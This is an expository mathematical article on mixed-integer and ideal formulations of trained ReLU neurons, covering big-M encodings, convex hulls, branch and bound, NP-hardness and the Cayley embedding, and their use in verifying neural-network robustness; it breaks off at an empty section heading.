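# Ideal mixed-integer formulations of trained neurons and their use in verifying neural networks

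## Verifying a network as an optimisation problem

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network meets a requirement on every input in some set, not only on a sample of test inputs. One way is to write the network exactly as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. A general-purpose solver can then search for the worst input or prove that no input violates the requirement. Two exact descriptions of the same network can take very different times to solve, depending on which linear inequalities describe each neuron. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on small image classifiers in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. The tightest descriptions are called *ideal formulations*.

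### Networks, neurons and the ReLU

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers $x$ from the previous layer, computes its pre-activation value $v = w \cdot x + b$, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to $v$. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the bias $b$, which are constants afterwards. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max\{0, v\}$. If $v$ is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs $v$. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

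A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. Once each neuron's phase (active or inactive) is fixed, the network is a single affine function on the inputs that produce those phases. The difficulty is the large number of possible phase combinations.

Our running example is a set of networks from Anderson and colleagues that classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The input is an image of 28 × 28 grey values between 0 and 1. The output is ten scores, one per digit, and the predicted digit is the one with the highest score.

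### The worst case as a maximum

Let $\tilde{x}$ be an image whose right class is $i$, and let $j$ be some wrong class. Write $f(x)_j$ for the score of class $j$ on input $x$. The question is how far the wrong score can exceed the right one if every pixel may move by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; f(\tilde{x}+a)_j - f(\tilde{x}+a)_i .$$

The condition $\|a\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no coordinate of the perturbation $a$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the allowed inputs form a box around the image. With ten digits, there are nine wrong classes, so there are nine such problems. If all nine maxima are negative, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

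Robustness of a classifier is only one instance. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, ask more generally whether $c \cdot f(x)$ stays below a constant $\beta$ for all $x$ in a region bounded by linear inequalities. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, also fold "and" and "or" conditions on the outputs into extra layers at the end of the network, so that a single number decides the property. (They minimise where the formula above maximises, which only flips the signs.)

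Their toy network is small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs $x_1, x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons

$$a = \max\{0,\, x_1 + x_2\}, \qquad b = \max\{0,\, -x_1 - x_2\},$$

with output $y = -a - b$. The claim to prove is $y > -5$. Put as a maximisation: how large can $a + b - 5$ get? At most one of $a$ and $b$ is nonzero at any input, so $a + b = |x_1 + x_2|$, which is at most 4. The maximum is −1. It is negative, so the claim holds at every one of the infinitely many inputs, with a margin of 1 to spare.

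If the claim is instead $y > -3$, the maximum of $a + b - 3$ is $+1$, attained at $(2, 2)$. That input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. The input $(1.6, 1.6)$ gives $+0.2$ and also refutes the claim, so the exact maximum isn't needed.

A sufficiently tight upper bound on the maximum can prove the original claim without the exact maximum. Each pre-activation value lies between −4 and 4, so $a \le 4$ and $b \le 4$, and therefore $a + b - 5 \le 3$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because a maximum of at most 3 could be positive or negative. An upper bound of −0.5, for example, would be tight enough.

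One allowed input with a positive value refutes the claim, and an upper bound below zero on the maximum value proves it. In optimisation, any allowed input is called a *feasible solution*, and its value is a lower bound on the maximum. An upper bound on the maximum is called a *dual bound*. Gradient-ascent attacks produce only feasible solutions, so when one fails, its output does not show whether the network is robust or the search got stuck.

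### Linear programs and relaxations

Dual bounds are easiest to get from linear programs. A linear program (LP) maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time. The points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities form a *polyhedron*. Its *extreme points*, or corners, are the points that do not lie strictly between two other points of the polyhedron. If a polyhedron is bounded, as all the ones here are, a linear function attains its maximum over the polyhedron at some extreme point.

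A ReLU doesn't fit into a linear program as it stands. Picture the first hidden neuron of the toy network, with the pre-activation value $v$ running from −4 to 4 along the horizontal axis and the output $a$ on the vertical one. The graph is a bent line: flat from $(-4, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$, then rising to $(4, 4)$. Now join the two ends with a straight line and fill in the area between. The result is a triangle, and it is the *convex hull* of the bent line, the smallest convex set that contains it. The triangle has three extreme points and three sides. The sides are its *facets*, the flat faces with one dimension less than the polyhedron itself, and each belongs to an inequality that the description cannot do without:

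$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge v, \qquad a \le \tfrac{1}{2}(v + 4).$$

Replacing each bent line by its triangle turns the toy problem into a linear program and improves the bound. The second neuron has pre-activation value $-v$, so its upper side is $b \le \tfrac{1}{2}(-v + 4)$. Adding the two upper sides cancels $v$ and gives $a + b \le 4$, so $a + b - 5 \le -1$, which proves the claim. An LP solver returns an optimal point and a multiplier for each inequality (here 1 and 1), called its dual value. Summing the inequalities, weighted by these multipliers, proves the bound.

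However, the linear program allows points that the network cannot produce. At $x = (0, 0)$ both neurons output 0, but the triangles allow $a = b = 2$. So an optimal point of the linear program may not be a counterexample, even if its value is positive.

An exact description gives each ReLU a variable $z$, equal to 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase, and adds linear inequalities that enforce the matching piece of the function for each value. The standard encoding is the big-M formulation. The result is a mixed-integer program for the whole network. Its *LP relaxation* lets each $z$ take any value between 0 and 1. Relaxing only adds feasible points, so the maximum of the relaxation is at least the true maximum and is a valid dual bound.

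### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose to prove the claim, one can split the problem into cases. In the toy example, where the crude bound was 3, the two cases are the phases of the first neuron. If it is active, then $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, which forces $b = 0$, and the crude bound becomes $4 + 0 - 5 = -1$. If it is inactive, then $a = 0$ and the bound is again $-1$. Both bounds are below zero, so the same crude method now proves the claim.

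This is *branch and bound*. Bunel and colleagues describe a version that, restated for maximisation, keeps a list of subproblems and the best value found so far. It repeatedly takes a subproblem, splits it either on the phase of a ReLU or by cutting the input box in two, and computes a feasible value and a dual bound for each part. It discards any part whose dual bound is below the best value found, since the maximum cannot be in it. For a yes-or-no question, the algorithm can start with zero as the best value, discard every part with a negative bound, and stop when it finds a point with a positive value or has no parts left.

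Current tools use the same scheme, though many compute their bounds with methods faster than an LP solver. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) use graphics processors to shrink the input region and tighten the bounds inside the network at each split. They report up to 96% fewer subproblems on some benchmarks. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2025.

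### Why the problem is NP-hard

Once every phase is fixed, the problem is a linear program. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ combinations of phases. A method that examines far fewer would be preferable, but probably none does so for all networks. The problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including thousands of puzzles and scheduling tasks for which nobody has found a fast method.

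The shortest way to see this is an example in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. In the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, one divides the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each vertex an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and give each edge two ReLUs that together compute $|x_i - x_j|$:

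$$\max\{0,\, x_i - x_j\} + \max\{0,\, x_j - x_i\}.$$

The network outputs the sum over all edges. This sum is convex in each input, so moving an input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger output, never lowers the sum. Moving every input in turn this way shows that the maximum is reached at a point where all inputs are 0 or 1. At such a point, the output is the number of edges between the vertices whose inputs are 0 and those whose inputs are 1. Maximising the output of this one-hidden-layer network therefore solves Max-Cut.

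For three vertices, all joined to one another, the maximum is 2. The triangle relaxation, however, lets every edge contribute 1 at any input, which gives a bound of 3. It therefore fails to prove the true claim that the output never exceeds 2.5. Splitting on which end of an edge has the larger input fixes both ReLUs of that edge, but after one such split the bound is still 3 on both sides. The proof takes six final subproblems, each with a bound of 2. That tree is small, but unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no splitting rule combined with a quickly computable bound keeps the tree small on every graph.

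The hardness result is older. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) encoded 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses that each offer three alternatives. The expression $1 - \max\{0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3\}$ is 1 if at least one of the 0-1 inputs $q$ is 1, and 0 if none is, so one ReLU can represent one clause. The harder part is keeping the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the component meant to do this let through every value from 0 to 1. They repaired the proof by replacing it with a component that tests whether $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}| = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which holds only at 0 and 1. They also showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness.

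Other restrictions on the network give limited help. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) for networks with a single input and only four neurons per layer, if their depth is unrestricted. If the number of inputs $d$ and the number of layers $\ell$ are both fixed, enumerating all the linear pieces takes roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. This is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent is very large for an MNIST image, where $d$ is 784. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this brute-force approach is essentially optimal under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, and that even approximating the maximum to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

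NP-hardness concerns the worst case over an infinite family of networks, so it does not imply that a given network is hard to verify. The networks in the proofs are also built to encode puzzles, not trained on data. Soltanalian shows that the hardness does not depend entirely on finely tuned weights. Under a standard complexity assumption, no complete verifier is fast on average for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias. But the result allows for an adversarially chosen starting network, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks.

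The number of ReLUs in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, 45 prototype controllers for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, although no computer could check all $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter during the search. A ReLU whose pre-activation value keeps one sign over the whole input region is *stable*; it acts as a linear function and needs no 0-1 variable. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of nonlinear neurons is bounded. With no nonlinear neurons, it is a linear program. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves fewer unstable neurons, so a network that is easy to verify on a small box can be intractable on a larger one.

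### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier may not certify a false property. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Branch and bound on an exact formulation is complete. An *incomplete* verifier computes one dual bound, usually from a relaxation that it can solve in polynomial time, and reports a proof if the bound has the right sign. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and the network may well be robust. The triangle relaxation gives this result on the three-vertex network above.

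In practice the distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is less sharp, since a complete verifier that hits its time limit also returns "unknown". Both kinds also depend on a tight relaxation. An incomplete verifier needs one to get a proof at all, and a complete verifier needs one to discard subproblems before they become too numerous.

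## The big-M encoding and what makes an encoding ideal

Most work on exact verification describes each ReLU with the *big-M formulation*. Suppose the pre-activation value $v$ lies between known bounds $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. (Otherwise the neuron is stable.) The output $y$ and the phase variable $z$ then satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le v - l(1-z), \qquad y \le u z, \qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

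These constraints encode a ReLU because $z$ determines which of the two upper bounds on $y$ takes effect. If $z = 1$, the inequality $y \le v - l(1-z)$ becomes $y \le v$. Together with $y \ge v$ it gives $y = v$, and $y \ge 0$ then forces $v \ge 0$, so the neuron is active. The other upper bound, $y \le uz$, becomes $y \le u$, which always holds. If $z = 0$, the inequality $y \le uz$ becomes $y \le 0$. Together with $y \ge 0$ it gives $y = 0$, and $y \ge v$ then forces $v \le 0$. The other upper bound becomes $y \le v - l$, which always holds.

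Conversely, every pre-activation value and its ReLU output together satisfy the inequalities for some $z$ (for either value of $z$ if $v = 0$). Gokavarapu (2025) writes out both directions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* and adds that encoding every neuron this way describes the whole network exactly, provided that all the bounds hold on the input region.

The "M" stands for a constant large enough that an inequality imposes no restriction when $z$ switches it off. Here the constants are $-l$ and $u$. If a constant is too small, the encoding excludes real outputs of the neuron, and a verifier might then "prove" something false. A constant that is too large doesn't cause this error, but it has a drawback discussed below.

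### A single input

For a single input, the LP relaxation is as good as one could hope. Take the first hidden neuron of the toy network from the previous section, with $l = -4$ and $u = 4$. Its relaxation is a region in three dimensions, with coordinates $(v, y, z)$, and four inequalities bound it. At a corner, at least three of them hold with equality. There are four ways to pick three, and they give the four points

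$$(-4, 0, 0), \quad (0, 0, 0), \quad (0, 0, 1), \quad (4, 4, 1).$$

Each of these points satisfies the remaining inequality, so the region is a tetrahedron with these corners. The other inequalities imply $0 \le z \le 1$.

All four corners have a $z$ of 0 or 1, even though the relaxation allows fractional values. A formulation with this property is called *ideal*. The same calculation works for any $l < 0 < u$, and Anderson and colleagues state the result for this general case. A linear function attains its maximum over the tetrahedron at some corner, and every corner is a true input-output pair of the neuron with the correct phase, so an LP solver can replace an integer solver for this neuron on its own.

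### Eliminating z gives the triangle

Projecting the tetrahedron onto the $(v, y)$ plane gives the triangle used earlier to relax this neuron in the toy network. The projection for general bounds takes only a little algebra.

Fix $v$ and $y$ and ask which values of $z$ are possible. The inequality $y \le uz$ means $z \ge y/u$. The inequality $y \le v - l(1-z)$ rearranges to $z \le (v - l - y)/(-l)$, where $-l$ is positive. So there is a suitable $z$ exactly when

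$$\frac{y}{u} \;\le\; \frac{v - l - y}{-l},$$

and because $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge v$, any such $z$ automatically lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $y$ gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge v$, this is the *triangle relaxation*.

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) gives a shorter derivation. Since $z$ does not appear in the objective of the verification problem, we can choose the value that allows $y$ the largest range. That value is $z = (v-l)/(u-l)$, the relative position of $v$ between its bounds, and it makes the two upper bounds on $y$ equal. The paper calls the result the Planet relaxation, after the verifier for which Ehlers proposed it in 2017. So verifiers that use the triangle get the same bounds as those that relax the big-M formulation, if they start from the same $l$ and $u$.

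### Several inputs

A neuron in a real network has many inputs, and $v$ is an affine function of them, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Let $x$ range over a box domain $[L, U]$, and write $M^-$ and $M^+$ for the smallest and largest values of $f$ on the box. These are easy to compute: to get $M^+$, put each coordinate with a positive weight at its upper bound and each coordinate with a negative weight at its lower bound. Substituting $f(x)$ for $v$ gives the big-M formulation that most papers use:

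$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge f(x), \quad y \le f(x) - M^-(1-z), \quad y \le M^+ z, \quad L \le x \le U, \quad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

The big-M encoding is exact when $z$ is 0 or 1. It is also compact, with one 0-1 variable and a few inequalities per neuron, regardless of the number of inputs. But its relaxation is looser than it needs to be.

Anderson and colleagues show this with a neuron that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$. Here $M^- = -1.5$ and $M^+ = 0.5$, so the two upper bounds are

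$$y \le x_1 + x_2 - 1.5z \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \le 0.5z.$$

The point $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 0.25$, $z = 0.5$ is feasible for the relaxation, because the right-hand sides are $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ and $0.25$. The neuron's real output at $(1, 0)$ is $\max\{0, -0.5\} = 0$.

This point lies outside even the convex hull of the graph. A convex relaxation of a bent surface has to include some points off the surface, but it need not include any outside the hull. To see that the point is outside, consider the inequality $y \le 0.5\,x_2$, which holds everywhere on the graph. When the neuron is inactive, it holds because $y = 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0$. When the neuron is active, $y = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5 \le x_2 - 0.5$ because $x_1 \le 1$, and $x_2 - 0.5 \le 0.5\,x_2$ because $x_2 \le 1$. A linear inequality that holds on the graph also holds on its convex hull, but this point violates it, since $y = 0.25$ and $0.5\,x_2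 = 0$ there.

By symmetry, $y \le 0.5\,x_1$ is also valid, and these two inequalities make up the whole upper side of the hull. The triangle relaxation for this neuron, with $l = -1.5$ and $u = 0.5$, says

$$y \;\le\; \frac{0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5 + 1.5)}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{4}.$$

This bound is the average of $0.5\,x_1$ and $0.5\,x_2$, whereas the hull enforces the smaller of the two. The two bounds differ by $|x_1 - x_2|/4$, which is zero on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ and largest at the corners $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The region that the big-M relaxation allows for $(x, y)$ has about 57% more volume than the hull.

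A gap like this costs branching. Suppose the task is to prove that $y - 0.5\,x_2$ never exceeds 0.1. Its true maximum is 0. The big-M relaxation gives a bound of 0.25, so a solver must split on $z$, after which the bound is 0 on both sides. Now take ten copies of the neuron, each with its own pair of inputs, and ask for the same bound of 0.1 on the sum of the ten expressions. Any subproblem in which even one neuron is still unsplit has a bound of at least 0.25, so plain branch and bound finishes with $2^{10} = 1024$ subproblems. With the inequality $y \le 0.5\,x_2$ added for each neuron, the first linear program settles the matter. (A commercial solver would probably avoid much of that tree, since it adds cutting planes of its own.)

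### Why big-M sees only f(x)

The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ both give $f(x) = -0.5$, and the big-M relaxation allows $y$ to reach 0.25 at both. That bound is correct for a convex relaxation at $(0.5, 0.5)$, because the hull must contain the midpoint of the graph points at $(0, 0)$, where the neuron outputs 0, and $(1, 1)$, where it outputs 0.5. But $(1, 0)$ is a corner of the box and not an average of other allowed inputs, so the hull contains only the true output there, which is 0.

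The big-M formulation does not distinguish between the two inputs. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the inequalities link $y$ and $z$ to $x$ only through $f(x)$, and that the bounds on the individual coordinates affect $z$ only after being summed into $M^-$ and $M^+$. With a single input and a nonzero weight, no information is lost, since $f(x)$ determines $x$.

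The loss can be as large as one likes. Anderson and colleagues take an even number $\eta$ of inputs, each between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, and let $f(x)$ be their sum. At the input

$$\hat{x} = (\gamma, -\gamma, \gamma, -\gamma, \ldots, \gamma, -\gamma)$$

the terms cancel and the neuron outputs 0. Since $\hat{x}$ is a corner of the box, the hull allows only $y = 0$. The constants are $M^+ = \gamma\eta$ and $M^- = -\gamma\eta$, so with $z = \tfrac{1}{2}$ both upper bounds on $y$ equal $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\eta$. A neuron that added up 784 pixel changes of at most 0.1 each would have a gap of 39.2 at this input.

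Part of that growth is only a matter of scale, because the gap is half of the neuron's largest output, $\gamma\eta$, for any $\gamma$ and $\eta$. The family still shows that no fixed error bound can hold for the big-M relaxation, even with the number of inputs held constant, and that the error can be half of the neuron's output range at an input where an exact relaxation has no error.

All of this assumes the best possible constants. In a deep network, the bounds on a neuron's inputs come from an earlier bounding step and are often loose. If the two-input neuron used $M^- = -3$ and $M^+ = 2$ in place of $-1.5$ and $0.5$, its relaxation would allow $y = 1$ at $(1, 0)$, twice the largest value that the neuron outputs anywhere on the box. According to *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019), which embeds trained networks in larger planning problems, weak relaxations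 from large constants can severely slow the solver. Tightening the constants is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot close the gap in the examples above, where the constants were already exact.

### Valid, sharp and ideal formulations

To say precisely what big-M lacks, one needs to separate a few properties. Let $G$ be the graph of the neuron over its input domain, that is, the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in which $x$ is an allowed input and $y$ the output. A formulation consists of a polyhedron $Q$ and the demand that certain variables be 0 or 1. The points of $Q$ have coordinates $x$ and $y$, one or more 0-1 variables $z$, and sometimes extra continuous variables as well. To *project* $Q$ onto $(x, y)$ is to keep those coordinates of each point and drop the rest. Anderson and colleagues define four properties:

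- A formulation is *valid* if the points of $Q$ with 0-1 values of $z$ project onto exactly $G$.
- It is *sharp* if the whole of $Q$, including the points with fractional $z$, projects onto exactly the convex hull of $G$.
- It is *hereditarily sharp* if it remains sharp after one fixes any of the variables $z$ at 0 or 1, as branch and bound does.
- It is *ideal* if every extreme point of $Q$ has 0-1 values of $z$.

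For a single input, big-M has all four properties. For several inputs it is valid, but in general it is neither sharp nor ideal.

The terms "sharp" and "locally ideal" predate their use on neural networks. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (Vielma, 2015) surveys mixed-integer formulations in general, where a textbook model can easily be too weak or too big to solve. It credits "sharp" to Jeroslow and Lowe, and "locally ideal" to Padberg and Rijal. "Locally" means that the property applies to one chosen part of a model rather than the whole. Usage varies, though. For instance, Gokavarapu labels a theorem "ideality", but it proves that the single-input big-M relaxation projects onto the triangle, which is sharpness in the terms used here.

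### Why nothing is tighter than the hull

No valid formulation has an LP relaxation that allows less than the convex hull of the graph. The argument has four premises.

1. Every point of $G$ is in the projection of $Q$. This is part of being valid: each pair $(x, y)$ on the graph needs some values of the other variables that put it into $Q$.
2. $Q$ is convex, because linear inequalities define it. If two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point between them.
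3. The projection of a convex set is convex. Dropping coordinates turns a line segment into a line segment (or a point).
4. Any convex set that contains $G$ contains the convex hull of $G$. This is what "smallest convex set" means.

The first three premises imply that the projection of $Q$ is a convex set containing $G$, and the fourth then implies that it contains the convex hull of $G$. The LP relaxation of a sharp formulation projects to exactly this hull, so no LP relaxation can give a better bound for this graph.

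For a single neuron, that bound is exact. Each point of the hull is a weighted average of points of $G$, so the value of a linear function at that point is the same weighted average of its values at those points of $G$, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The maximum of a linear function of $x$ and $y$ over the hull therefore equals its maximum over $G$.

Improving on this limit requires dropping one of the argument's premises. The argument assumes that the relaxation is convex but not that it is polyhedral, so the limit also applies to convex relaxations of the same graph with curved boundaries. It does not apply after branching, which splits the graph into two cases with separate convex hulls instead of a single convex region. One can also discard points of the graph that cannot matter for the question at hand. The formulation is then no longer valid for $G$, though it may still be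 adequate for that question. Another option is to replace $G$ with a different set, one with a smaller input domain or more than one neuron.

### Ideal implies sharp

The hull argument gives one half of the proof: the projection of $Q$ contains the convex hull of $G$. For the other half, suppose the formulation is valid and ideal, and that $Q$ is bounded, as it is for neurons on a box. Take any point of $Q$. It is a weighted average of extreme points of $Q$. Each of those has 0-1 values of $z$, because the formulation is ideal, and so projects to a point of $G$, because the formulation is valid. Projection preserves weighted averages. The chosen point therefore projects to a weighted average of points of $G$, which lies in the hull. (Vielma's proof also covers unbounded polyhedra, where one has to deal with directions that run off to infinity.)

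An ideal formulation is also hereditarily sharp. Fixing a binary variable at 0 or 1 restricts $Q$ to one of its faces, because $0 \le z \le 1$ throughout $Q$. The extreme points of a face are extreme points of $Q$, so $z$ still has 0-1 values there, and the face is itself ideal and hence sharp. If a solver starts with an ideal formulation of a neuron, the formulation therefore stays ideal at every node of the branch-and-bound tree.

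### Sharp does not imply ideal

The two-input neuron shows that the converse fails. Adding the inequalities $y \le 0.5\,x_1$ and $y \le 0.5\,x_2$ to its big-M formulation makes it sharp, since its projection is then exactly the hull. At the input $(1, 0)$ the output has to be 0, and the remaining inequality on $z$ becomes $0 \le 1 - 1.5z$, which permits any $z$ up to $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Because $(1, 0)$ is a corner of the box, the point with $x = (1,0)$, $y = 0$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}$ is an extreme point of the relaxation. The neuron is inactive at this input, so an ideal formulation would permit only $z = 0$.

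An LP solver may return such a point. Its $x$ and $y$ are a true input and output, so the bound is fine, but $z$ is fractional. Vielma describes the consequence using a different piecewise-linear function. A general-purpose solver has no information about the structure behind the variables, so it has to branch even though the LP solution already gives the right answer, unless a rounding heuristic happens to find an integral version of it.

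Anderson and colleagues give a subtler case, a sharp formulation for the maximum of any number of affine functions. It has one 0-1 variable per function, and these variables add up to 1, so a fractional $z$ acts as a set of weights. Suppose each function is evaluated at its own input, which can be anywhere in the domain as long as the weighted average of the inputs is $x$. The largest $y$ that the formulation allows at a given $x$ and $z$ is the largest weighted average of the functions' values over all such choices of inputs. The only lower limits on $y$ are the functions' values at $x$.

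An ideal formulation is stricter about the choice of inputs. Each function may only use inputs at which it really is the largest.

The function $\max\{1 - x,\, 0,\, x - 2\}$ for $x$ between 0 and 3 illustrates the difference. It falls from 1 to 0, stays at 0 between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and rises back to 1. (The plot's caption in Anderson and colleagues' paper gives the domain as $[0, 2]$, but the plotted ranges fit $[0, 3]$.) The point with $x = 1.5$ and $z = (0, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ puts half the weight on the constant 0 and half on $x - 2$.

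Under the sharp formulation, the constant can be evaluated at 0 and the function $x - 2$ at 3. These inputs average 1.5, as required, and give the values 0 and 1, so $y$ can be as large as 0.5. Under an ideal formulation, the constant must be evaluated between 1 and 2, and $x - 2$ between 2 and 3. The only such inputs that average 1.5 are 1 and 2, where both values are 0, so $y = 0$.

So the sharp formulation is not ideal. If it were, the point with $y = 0.5$ would be a weighted average of feasible points with 0-1 values of $z$. Because the weight on $1 - x$ is zero, these could only be graph points from the other two pieces, half from each, and we have just seen that those average to $y = 0$. The point does not contradict sharpness, because the pair $(1.5, 0.5)$ lies in the hull of the graph. It is the average of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(2.5, 0.5)$, which belong to the two sloping pieces, so the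 $z$ that matches this average is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \tfrac{1}{2})$.

The same point raises a question about Anderson and colleagues' claim that this formulation is hereditarily sharp. If a solver fixes the variable of $1 - x$ at 0, the remaining part of the graph runs from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$. Its hull reaches only 0.25 at $x = 1.5$, but the formulation still allows 0.5. Their proof treats a function whose variable is 0 as if it had been deleted from the maximum, and 0.5 is the correct limit for the smaller maximum of 0 and $x - 2$ over the whole range from 0 to 3. So the claim seems to hold for that smaller maximum, but not for the remaining part of the original graph.

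This example requires at least three functions. Anderson and colleagues prove that their sharp formulation is already ideal for the maximum of two functions, which includes the ReLU.

Vielma shows that a formulation without auxiliary variables, in which the 0-1 variables are coordinates of the set being modelled, is ideal exactly when it is sharp. This suggests constructing an ideal formulation by first attaching $z$ to the points of the graph and then taking the convex hull, as the Cayley embedding does.

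### Tightest for which set?

"Tightest" always refers to a particular set, so two correct results can seem to contradict each other. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calls the triangle the optimal convex relaxation of a ReLU, while Anderson and colleagues show that the same triangle can be arbitrarily loose. The triangle is the convex hull of all pairs $(v, y)$, so no convex relaxation is tighter given only the bounds on $v$. The graph of the neuron consists of pairs $(x, y)$, and its convex hull also takes account of where in the box the input lies. Salman and colleagues stress that they mean optimal for the single nonlinear constraint, and they place the work of Anderson and colleagues outside their framework.

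The hull also depends on the input domain. For the two-input neuron on the unit square, the largest $y$ in the hull at the input $(0.75, 0.75)$ is 0.375. If both inputs are known to be at least 0.5, it drops to 0.25. An ideal formulation for the larger box is therefore still valid on the smaller one but no longer the tightest, so it can be worth rebuilding when the solver finds tighter bounds on $x$.

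In deeper layers, the box only approximates the set of inputs a neuron can receive. The hidden neurons $a$ and $b$ of the toy network each range from 0 to 4, but they are never both positive. Suppose a further neuron computes $\max\{0,\, a + b - 5\}$. On the box, $a + b$ can reach 8, so the neuron looks unstable and its hull allows outputs up to 3. In the actual network, $a + b$ is at most 4, so the neuron always outputs 0. An ideal formulation over the box cannot reflect this, because the box contains inputs that the earlier layer never produces.

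A sharp formulation of the entire network's graph would turn verification into a single linear program, with no branching. But Vielma remarks that constructing such a joint formulation is normally harder than solving the original problem, which is NP-hard for networks. Anderson and colleagues therefore prove their results for one neuron at a time and combine the neurons' formulations to model the network, although the combined formulation need not be ideal even when each neuron's is.

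## The Cayley embedding

For a ReLU with one input between −4 and 4, the relaxed big-M formulation was a tetrahedron. In the coordinates $(v, y, z)$, its corners $(-4, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$ are the ends of the flat piece of the neuron's graph, and its corners $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(4, 4, 1)$ are the ends of the rising piece. The tetrahedron is therefore the convex hull of the two pieces when the flat one is placed at height $z = 0$ and the rising one at $z = 1$. This construction, called the *Cayley embedding*, is always ideal, and for neurons with several inputs it generally gives a smaller region than big-M does.

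### Building the embedding

Suppose a neuron outputs the largest of $K$ affine functions $f^k(x) = w^k \cdot x + b^k$, where $x$ ranges over a bounded polyhedron $D$. For the ReLU, $K = 2$ and one of the functions is 0. The construction has four steps.

1. Cut the graph into its linear pieces. Let $D_k$ be the part of $D$ where $f^k$ is the largest function. Piece $k$ consists of the points $(x, f^k(x))$ with $x$ in $D_k$. It is a polyhedron, because linear inequalities describe $D_k$ and the output is an affine function of $x$.
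2. Attach a label to each piece. Piece $k$ gets the unit vector $e^k$, which has a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere, so its points become $(x, f^k(x), e^k)$.
3. Take the convex hull of all the labelled pieces together. Call it $Q$.
4. Treat the label as a variable $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_K)$ and require each $z_k$ to be 0 or 1.

With two pieces, $z_1 + z_2 = 1$ everywhere in $Q$, so one coordinate determines the other. A ReLU therefore needs only the single phase variable $z$ that big-M uses.

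### Why it is ideal

Anderson and colleagues note that the resulting formulation is ideal directly from the definition. Every point of $Q$ is a weighted average of points from the labelled pieces. If a point does not belong to any labelled piece, the average must give positive weight to at least two different points. The point then lies strictly between two other points of $Q$, so it isn't an extreme point. Hence every extreme point belongs to a labelled piece, and its $z$ is that piece's unit vector.

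The formulation must also be valid, meaning that the points of $Q$ with 0-1 labels form exactly the graph once the labels are dropped. Every point of the graph belongs to some piece, so it appears in $Q$ with that piece's label. Conversely, any point of $Q$ with $z = e^k$ is a weighted average of labelled points. Only points from piece $j$ contribute to the coordinate $z_j$, so $z_j$ is the total weight on that piece. All the weight is therefore on piece $k$, and since that piece is convex, it contains the point's $(x, y)$.

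Finally, $Q$ is a polyhedron because each bounded piece is the convex hull of its finitely many corners. The argument doesn't require the pieces to come from a neuron. *Embedding Formulations and Complexity for Unions of Polyhedra* (Vielma, 2015) proves the same result for any finite union of polyhedra with corners, including unbounded ones if they all extend to infinity in the same directions.

### The two-input neuron again

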